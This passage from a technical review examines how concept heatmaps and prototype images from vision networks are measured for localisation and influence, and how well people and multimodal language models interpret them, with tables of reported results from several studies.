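The peak is almost always on the bird, but about half of the activation lies outside it (the ratio inside is 0.507). An evenly spread heatmap would have a ratio equal to the bird's share of the image, so 0.507 is hard to judge without knowing that share. Ozdemir and colleagues picked the two concepts by hand and scored them against an outline of the whole bird. The result shows that a concept can find the bird, but not whether a concept such as "beak" would find the beak.

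Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) present a benchmark in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that measures whether the important concepts are present and whether they are in the right place. They applied it to a *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*, which adds named concepts to a network after training. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate about 100 images that show it from about 100 that don't, and the classifier's direction becomes the concept direction.

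The *concept existence metric* is the share of a prediction's most important concepts that the annotations list for that image. The annotations listed the top concept for 49.3% of the test images, and for 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

Their *concept location metric* checks whether the centre of the named part lies in the most strongly highlighted pixels. For the top concept, the results are close to what a randomly placed region of the same size would achieve:

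| Share of the image highlighted | Part centre inside | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, build chance into the measure. They calculate the intersection over union at many thresholds and take the area under the resulting curve. They do the same for a random region and for an ideal one, and then compute

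normalised region accuracy = (area − random area) / (ideal area − random area)

If the heatmap's area is 0.30, a random heatmap's is 0.20 and the ideal heatmap's is 0.70, the accuracy is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.2, even though 0.30 might look good for a large object.

The score also depends on how researchers choose the heatmap. Kuroki and Yamasaki's method produces several candidate maps per concept. On a ResNet50, it scored 0.361 when they kept the best match to the annotation among the top four candidates, and 0.239 when they kept the one the method ranked first. The second score is the relevant one for ordinary photographs, which have no annotation to choose by.

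### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

A heatmap can accurately show what the model used and still miss the part that people marked. In the patch-based model, the concept score comes entirely from the strongest cell, which depends only on its own patch. If the heatmap for "yellow wing" peaks on the head, the model took its evidence from the head and has learned something other than what the label describes.

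The blurring test supports the same conclusion. With labels by species, blurring the head lowered the patch-based model's concept scores by 0.755 on average, compared with 0.135 for blurring other parts.

Conversely, a program that ignored the network and outlined the bird with a segmentation tool would score very well on the inside-activation ratio but reveal nothing about the concept. Methods that smooth a heatmap until it follows the edges of objects have the same problem to a lesser degree.

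Comparing a mask with annotations tests the concept's name, while blanking tests the mask itself. If a mask passes the blanking test but misses the annotated part, the concept probably needs a different name. If it matches the annotation but fails the blanking test, the problem is more likely in how the mask was drawn, and the researcher should trace the concept score back to the pixels.

The annotations also contain errors. In CUB, species-level and image-level labels agree for only about 82% of image-concept pairs, partly because a bird's legs or tail may be out of view. Even a model that highlights the right regions will therefore disagree with some human annotations.

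### Presence and influence

To measure whether a concept influences the prediction, researchers have to follow it from its layer to the output.

In ICE, a last-layer concept's contribution to a class score is the concept score times a fixed weight for that class. ICE calculates these weights for all concepts and classes as the matrix product PW, where P contains the concept directions and W the linear layer's weights. If "feathers" has a score of 4 and a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.4. If "hooked beak" has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 3, it contributes 1.5, even though its heatmap covers only a small spot and the feathers heatmap covers the whole bird.

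When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the annotations listed the top concept in 84.3% of the test images, but the share fell to 49.3% when they ranked concepts by value times weight. The concepts that influenced the model most were therefore often absent from the image, according to the annotators.

Before the last layer, the effect of one concept can depend on the others, so a fixed weight no longer describes it. CRAFT uses *total Sobol indices* instead. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the class output. After many repetitions, the index of concept k is

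S_k = E[ Var(output | all the other multipliers) ] / Var(output)

The numerator is the variation that concept k causes when the other concepts are held fixed, averaged over their possible values. The denominator is the total variation.

Suppose the output is 1 if concept A or concept B is present and 0 otherwise, and a third concept, C, is visible but unused. For simplicity, suppose also that each multiplier is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is then 1 in three of four cases, so its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Switching A on and off gives a variance of 0.25 when B is absent and 0 when B is present, which averages to 0.125. A's index is therefore 0.125 / 0.1875, or about 0.67. B has the same index, and C's is 0.

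Removing one concept at a time would have given A and B an importance of zero, just as occluding single patches did when either patch alone was enough. The indices of A and B add up to more than 1 because each includes the variation that the two cause together. An index also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the class output can rank as high as one that raises it.

The sign of a concept's contribution to a class can be the most useful part of the measurement. Kuroki and Yamasaki measured contributions by masking the channels most important to a concept one by one and recording how far the class output fell. For a photograph of an indigo bunting that a ResNet50 had classified as a goldfinch, the concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow regions corrected the prediction. They checked the contributions only on examples like this one, because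 nobody knows the true values.

Ozdemir and colleagues tested how much concepts influence predictions on 5,000 ImageNet images by removing concepts from their model's output. Removing the ten most important concepts changed the prediction for 16.9% of the images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. Some gap is expected because the output is a sum of concept contributions, so subtracting the ten largest terms has to lower it more than subtracting ten random ones. They also edited their own model's sum, not CLIP itself.

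In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) show a concept's presence and influence side by side. They studied a network that classifies face images as real or manipulated, and found 16 concepts in one of its later layers. To make the *presence map*, they apply a concept's detector to every cell, keep the cells above the detector's threshold and enlarge the result.

The *contribution map* is measured against neutral activations, in which every detector sits exactly at its threshold. The class output for these activations is subtracted from the output for the real image, and the difference is divided among the concepts and cells. A separate chart lists each concept's total and the remainder not assigned to any concept. A different choice of neutral activations would give different maps.

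Three of the concepts show why both maps are needed. The sensitivity score is positive if a concept pushes the output towards a class and negative if it pushes the output away:

| Concept | Present in real images | Present in "DeepFakes" images | Sensitivity of "real" | Sensitivity of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6, background | 100% | 100% | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| c0, real skin | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | −0.29 |
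| c3, fake mouth | 13.0% | 81.7% | −0.38 | 0.97 |

The test data covers four manipulation methods, including "DeepFakes". The background and skin concepts both appear in every image, but the background concept barely affects the output, while the skin concept pushes it clearly towards "real", presumably because its strength varies. How often a concept appears therefore doesn't reveal this difference, and a thresholded presence map also hides differences in strength.

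### What a caption should state

Most of the errors in these pictures come from choices that a viewer cannot see, so the caption has to state them.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The layer, the size of its grid and how the concept was found | Readers cannot judge how precise the outline can be |
| Image pool | The collection searched, and whether it covers one class or all | A label may fit only the images that were searched |
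| Pooling rule | Mean, maximum or another rule | Readers may take a widespread weak response for a strong one |
| Projection method | The type of upsampling or attribution, and any rescaling | Readers may take the place where a concept fires for the place of its evidence |
| Threshold | The value, and whether it comes from one image or a dataset | An image without the concept may still have a mask |
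| Selection | How the concepts and images were chosen, and how many were left out | Readers may take the best cases for typical ones |

Papers usually describe rescaling in too little detail, but Ozdemir and colleagues describe theirs fully enough for other researchers to repeat it. They divide each patch's concept values by the largest absolute value in that patch, then subtract the average over all concepts. A heatmap for "a blue-gray body" therefore depends on which other concepts are in the vocabulary, and a patch with weak responses can look as bright as one with strong responses.

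Choosing examples by hand is reasonable when the aim is to illustrate a point. Saralajew and colleagues state that they chose three concepts to show different kinds of behaviour and displayed the five strongest patches for each. A figure meant to show what a typical concept looks like needs randomly chosen concepts.

For the invented example of map A, a full caption could read:

"This is concept 7 of 25, chosen by a single random draw, from non-negative matrix factorisation of the last convolutional layer (4 × 4 grid). The three images have the highest mean of the concept map among 1,300 photographs that the network classified as dogs. Each grid cell is shown as one 56-pixel square, without smoothing. Each map is thresholded at half of its own range, and its largest raw value is printed below the image. In the blanking test, the mask alone keeps 80% of the concept score, and a random region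 of the same size keeps 8%."

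## What people and language models conclude from the pictures

A viewer can misread a concept picture even when it has a full caption. Researchers have measured how often this happens by showing the pictures to people, and more recently to language models, and scoring their answers. A right answer means different things in different tasks. A viewer can correctly match two pictures just because they look alike, without knowing how the network will treat a new photograph. Naming a concept is harder, because the viewer has to pick one property out of everything the pictures share.

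### Matching a highlighted area to a concept

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested 157 people on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the published version of the ICE paper. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted, next to five rows of five prototype images. Each row illustrated a different concept from the same class. The participant chose the row that matched the photograph, then labeled each row in one or two words. Participants saw five practice images before the 15 test images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

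Zhang and colleagues divided the participants into nine groups of about 17 people. Each group saw concepts from one network, found by one method.

| Network and data | Method | Correct matches | Confidence | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 77.7% | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Clustering | 66.3% | 75.6% | 0.56 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | PCA | 37.8% | 78.3% | 0.52 |
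| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 69.3% | 0.57 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Clustering | 44.8% | 75.1% | 0.53 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | PCA | 40.0% | 76.0% | 0.49 |
| ResNet50, birds | NMF | 81.1% | 79.5% | 0.70 |
| ResNet50, birds | Clustering | 78.6% | 75.0% | 0.70 |
| ResNet50, birds | PCA | 57.0% | 61.1% | 0.59 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3.

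More surprisingly, the confidence column shows that on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts from the ResNet50 were as confident as people who saw NMF concepts, although they were right in fewer than four trials out of ten, compared with three out of four for NMF. Confidence here is a self-rating, so 78% doesn't mean that they expected to be right 78% of the time, but their rating should have been lower if they had noticed that the pictures were unclear. A row of photographs with neat highlighted areas apparently makes viewers feel they have understood something whether or not they have. A researcher's impression that a figure is clear is therefore only weak evidence that it is. On the bird photographs, confidence did drop along with accuracy, so people sometimes notice the problem.

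The written labels did not show the difference either. Zhang and colleagues compared word vectors to measure how similar the participants' labels were, and the three methods did not differ significantly on ImageNet. All five rows came from one class, so people who couldn't tell the rows apart probably still wrote related words.

PCA did worst with people, although it reproduced the networks' outputs most accurately. It allows negative amounts, so each of its directions describes what lies at both ends, but prototype images show only one of them.

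Two design choices raise the scores. Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone who scored below 20%. About 40% of people who guessed on all 15 images would get fewer than three right and be excluded, and the rest would average about 27%. The PCA group's 37.8% is therefore closer to guessing than it looks. The researchers also took each test photograph from the 10% that activated the concept most, because a photograph of a dog's head cannot test a "tail" concept. This precaution is sensible, but it means the study measured how well people recognise strong examples.

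The matching task also cannot reveal a misplaced heatmap. If a concept always fires on the floor next to the object that makes it fire, viewers will correctly match the highlighted floor in the test photograph to the highlighted floor in one of the rows. A high score shows that a concept's highlighted areas look alike and differ from those of other concepts, but not that the highlighted pixels made the concept fire.

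Fel and colleagues ran a similar test of CRAFT's concepts, without heatmaps. They showed people five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed in 20% of trials. The 36 machine-learning experts succeeded in 70.2% and the 37 other participants in 61.1%. With the narrower sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in an earlier layer, the rates rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, but only the rise among the other participants was statistically significant.

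In another task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two suited it better. Both sets of participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. The task design partly explains this preference, because the sub-concept is narrower and usually contains the images most like the crop.

### Predicting how a unit will respond

If people understand what a unit detects, they should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of Inception V1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel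 more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The example images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. The synthetic images came from *feature visualisation*, in which a program changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the channel's activation. The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance without any examples. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. Many researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate what a unit responds to, since a photograph always contains irrelevant things too.

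A second experiment with 23 people varied how many examples each participant saw:

| Examples shown | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 91% | 72% |

A single prototype image is a poor guide to what a concept detects, even though many published figures show only one. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

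These participants saw whole images without heatmaps, so the results support using prototype images on their own. The results also show that people can predict a response without being able to name the concept. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from the extreme ends of each channel's range because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested less extreme photographs. They ran the same task online with more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine networks, and collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

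Their main question was whether larger models are easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might need to pack fewer unrelated features into each, and training on more images might make its features more like human ones. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% on every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and people scored slightly lower on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

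The study covers only single units. Raters found sparse-autoencoder features more interpretable than raw neurons in every layer of a vision transformer. A newer network may therefore have interpretable concepts that do not correspond to single units.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks, a ResNet50 and its CLIP-trained version. The nine examples stayed the same, but the new photographs came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. At the 99th percentile, accuracy already fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Photographs at that point still activate the unit strongly, with only 12,000 of 1.2 million images above them, but the nine examples did not prepare people to recognize them.

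One explanation is that the unit responds to something else when it activates more weakly, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues reject this because the activations form one smooth hump that tapers off, with no separate peak of strong responses. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the unit responds to. The feature that responds to tennis balls when strongest and to empty courts when weaker could easily have a smooth distribution.

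Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether units with one compact bright spot in their maps are easier to interpret than units with diffuse activation. They found no reliable relationship, so a compact heatmap doesn't indicate that people will understand the concept. Units that fire rarely were not easier to interpret either.

### Predicting what the network will decide

Concept pictures are more useful if they help people predict the network's decisions. Fel and colleagues tested whether they do, using a benchmark from earlier work. Participants study images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, and try to work out the rule the network follows. They then predict its decisions on new images. The *utility* of an explanation is these participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanation helped.

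The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, participants have to discover a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. In the second, the classifier identifies leaves by features that non-experts find hard to see. The third concerns a classifier's mistakes on kit foxes and red foxes. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions, with the utility in brackets.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
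|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1) | 75.2% (1) | 59.9% (1) |
| Grad-CAM heatmap of the prediction | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, prototype images only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, prototype images and concept heatmaps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

On huskies and wolves, adding CRAFT's concept heatmaps to the prototype images raised people's scores for predicting the network's output by almost ten points, to nearly perfect. This is the best evidence that concept heatmaps help people understand a classifier. An ordinary heatmap of the prediction did nearly as well as the prototype images alone, presumably because seeing which parts of the image influenced the network was enough to reveal its bias.

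On the leaves, the heatmaps added only 1.5 points. Two ordinary attribution methods reached a utility of 1.13, so CRAFT's lead there is small.

On the foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and their accuracy of about 52% was close to guessing. The benchmark's control condition scored between 0.94 and 1.02 on the three tasks, so CRAFT's 0.87 is somewhat lower than random variation would usually produce. No method improved on the baseline, and the best, plain gradients, only equalled it. Fel and colleagues conclude that this task needs more work. The two foxes share nearly all their visible parts, so pictures of ears and fur may suggest rules that the classifier does not follow. One concept can be enough to reveal a classifier's bias, but errors between similar classes depend on how the classifier weighs many concepts.

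### Writing a name for the concept

Researchers usually want a label such as "table lamp" from a set of pictures. Bau and colleagues asked raters on Mechanical Turk to judge the labels that Network Dissection assigns. For each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, a rater saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Bau and colleagues evaluated only units for which raters had accepted a label that a person had written in an earlier study.

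| Layer | Units with an accepted human label | Human labels that a second group accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection can only choose from the labels in its image collection, and Bau and colleagues say it did poorly in layer 1 because there were too few suitable words for colours and textures. The accepted labels cover about 138 units in layer 5 (71% of 194), or 54% of the layer, and about 21 of the 96 units in layer 1, or 22%. These shares could be higher if some of the automatic labels for the remaining units are also good.

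Accepting a label is easier than producing one, because a rater who answers yes or no isn't shown alternatives and several phrases can describe the same 15 patches. The result therefore shows that many labels are acceptable descriptions, but not whether a narrower or broader label would better predict the unit's behaviour.

Testing whole networks with people is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per response, with 30 responses per feature, testing a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features would cost around $92,000. So researchers now give the pictures to language models that accept images.

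Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o to label neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images and has 352,256 neurons of the kind they studied. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4o five images that strongly activate the neuron, each covered by an overlay that was more transparent where the neuron was more active.

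Veiling the photographs changed the labels that GPT-4o produced. For one neuron, all five photographs showed indoor scenes. GPT-4o produced the label "things related to indoor settings or rooms" from the plain photographs and "things related to lamps" from the veiled ones. For another neuron, the veiled photographs led to the label "people holding or interacting with objects". A reader cannot tell from a plain photograph whether a neuron detects the lamp or the room around it, which is the main argument for adding heatmaps to prototype images. Xu and colleagues use these two neurons as illustrations, so they show that the veil can change a label but not how often it does.

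To score each label, the researchers gave it to Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines whatever a phrase describes. They set the outlined patches to 1 and the rest to 0, and calculated the correlation with the neuron's real activations, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Over 800 neurons that respond mainly to images, labels written from the images that activated each neuron most strongly scored 0.160 on average, only slightly more than the 0.140 for labels that GPT-4o wrote from randomly chosen images.

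A correlation of 0.16 means that the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Even an accurate label would score well below 1, because a mask of ones and zeros cannot reproduce graded activations and the outlining program makes mistakes. But 0.16 is still too low to treat such labels as reliable descriptions of individual neurons. The label "lamps" also describes only where the neuron fires, and the evidence that makes it fire may be elsewhere in the image.

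### Pictures against steering

A feature can also be labelled without any photographs that activate it. In *steering*, a researcher adds the feature's direction to the model's activations and observes the effect. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, did this in two models that combine an image encoder with a language model, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each image encoder. They then gave the encoder a blank white image and changed the vector h of every patch:

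h′ = h + α · d

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. The language model then described an image that contained only the added feature. Random directions gave much worse descriptions, so the descriptions depend on the feature and not only on the question.

Ferrando and colleagues compared labels produced by steering with labels that the same language model wrote from the five images that most strongly activated a feature. They showed these images either with every inactive patch covered (masks) or with the activation drawn over the whole photograph (heatmaps). They also combined the two labeling methods by steering the model while showing it the strongest images.

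Two of their scores measure different qualities of a label. *Overlap* is the intersection over union between the feature's active area and the area that a segmentation program outlines for the label. *AUC* is the probability that a picture made from the label by an image generator activates the feature more than a random photograph does.

| What the language model receives | Overlap, Gemma 3 | AUC, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 | AUC, InternVL3 |
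|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest images with masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Strongest images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Steering on a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Masks and steering | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
| Heatmaps and steering | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Steering alone matched masks on overlap but had the lowest AUC in both models. Adding steering to the strongest images raised every score in the table. Heatmaps had a higher AUC than masks but a lower overlap.

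The labels suggest why the two scores differ. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between steering and the strongest images. Many of these features responded to backgrounds, but the language model often named the animal in the foreground instead. For one such feature, the model wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from the strongest images, while steering gave a description of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

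With InternVL3, labels based on masked images named an animal instead of a background for 19 of the 300 features. Labels based on heatmaps did so for 125, or about 42%. The results for Gemma 3 were similar, although the paper's count of 125 doesn't match its percentage of 47.7%. A mask removes the animal, but a heatmap leaves it visible, and the language model apparently describes what stands out in the photograph even when the colours highlight another area.

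A wrong label can still get a good AUC if the images generated from it contain what the feature detects. For example, if a feature detects branches and its label is "bird on a branch", the image generator draws a branch as well as a bird, and the branch activates the feature. The label "indoor settings" for a lamp neuron would get a good AUC in the same way, since generated rooms often contain lamps. "Bird on a branch" scores worse on overlap, because the outline of a bird doesn't coincide with an area of twigs.

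The 300 features are a selected group, so 42% is not the rate for all features. The comparison also uses steering labels to decide which features are background features, so it could not count this error against steering. Nobody has shown these pictures to people in the same experiment, so people might make the mistake more or less often than a language model.

Larger language models produced better steering labels, with scores rising across the versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. All these scores therefore depend on the model interpreting the pictures as well as on the pictures. Steering also provides a different kind of evidence from a prototype image. It shows how the language model interprets a feature once it is present, but not which pixels produce the feature in a real photograph.

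### Telling two similar photographs apart

Gu and colleagues gave a language model a task similar to the one Borowski and colleagues gave people. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received evidence about a sparse-autoencoder feature and decided which of two new photographs activated it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pairs were hard because the two photographs had to be more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, and one had to activate the feature at least about seven times as strongly as the other. The test used 1,000 features, with five pairs each, for each combination of dataset and image model.

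The evidence was either a text label that the same language model had written from the images that activated the feature most strongly, or those images with heatmap overlays. In some trials the model also saw reconstructions or weakly activating images. Gu and colleagues make reconstructions by lowering or raising the feature in the patch vectors and decoding the altered vectors into an image. For one bird feature, the strongest and weakest photographs did not show whether it concerned the tail's colour, its pose or flight, but raising the feature turned the tail white.

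The table shows accuracy for features from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, on two collections of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Overlays | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Overlays and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Overlays and weak images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
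| Overlays, weak images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to the overlays raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars but lowered it by 3.3 points on ImageNet. With a second image model, SigLIP 2, reconstructions raised accuracy on all four collections, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Weak images helped more than reconstructions in all eight settings, by up to 6.9 points. Figures that show only the strongest images miss this improvement, which needs no decoder or intervention because weak images come from the same ranking as the prototypes.

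The text label did worse than the images it came from in every setting. A reader who summarizes the images in one sentence loses part of what they convey, which matters because large collections of features often have only text labels.

In a smaller test on 200 features from NABirds, Gu and colleagues found that the language model scored 70.6% with overlays and 67.0% with coloured outlines around the active patches. They suggest that overlays separate strong from weak regions more clearly. The difference is plausible but not large compared with the variation between sets of features. A separate test on 200 NABirds features gave 63.4% for the strongest images, about seven points below the overlay result.

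The scores that Ferrando and colleagues use barely distinguished the four kinds of evidence in Gu and colleagues' data. The overlap ranged from 0.232 to 0.248, and a score that uses CLIP to compare the label with the images ranged from 0.202 to 0.204. Gu and colleagues argue that the programs behind these scores cannot recognise fine details of species. This is a reason to trust predictions on new photographs more than small differences in overlap.

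The benchmark leaves out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. Such features misled the language model in Ferrando and colleagues' study, and many of them may fire away from the image evidence that triggers them. The 75% accuracy therefore applies to features that mostly fire on the object, and it could be lower for a whole dictionary.

Even a perfect score on such a task would not prove that a viewer knows what causes the feature to fire. For example, the "Despair" feature fires on the floor because of spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Someone who noticed that its strongest images are gloomy might predict its response to new photographs fairly well without connecting it to the pills. A direct test would use two copies of one photograph, one with the highlighted floor covered and the other with the pills covered, and ask which copy activates the feature more.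 Viewers who rely on the concept map would expect covering the floor to remove the feature, while those who have also seen the attribution map would expect the pills to matter. Running the network on both copies gives the right answer, so the test needs no human annotations.
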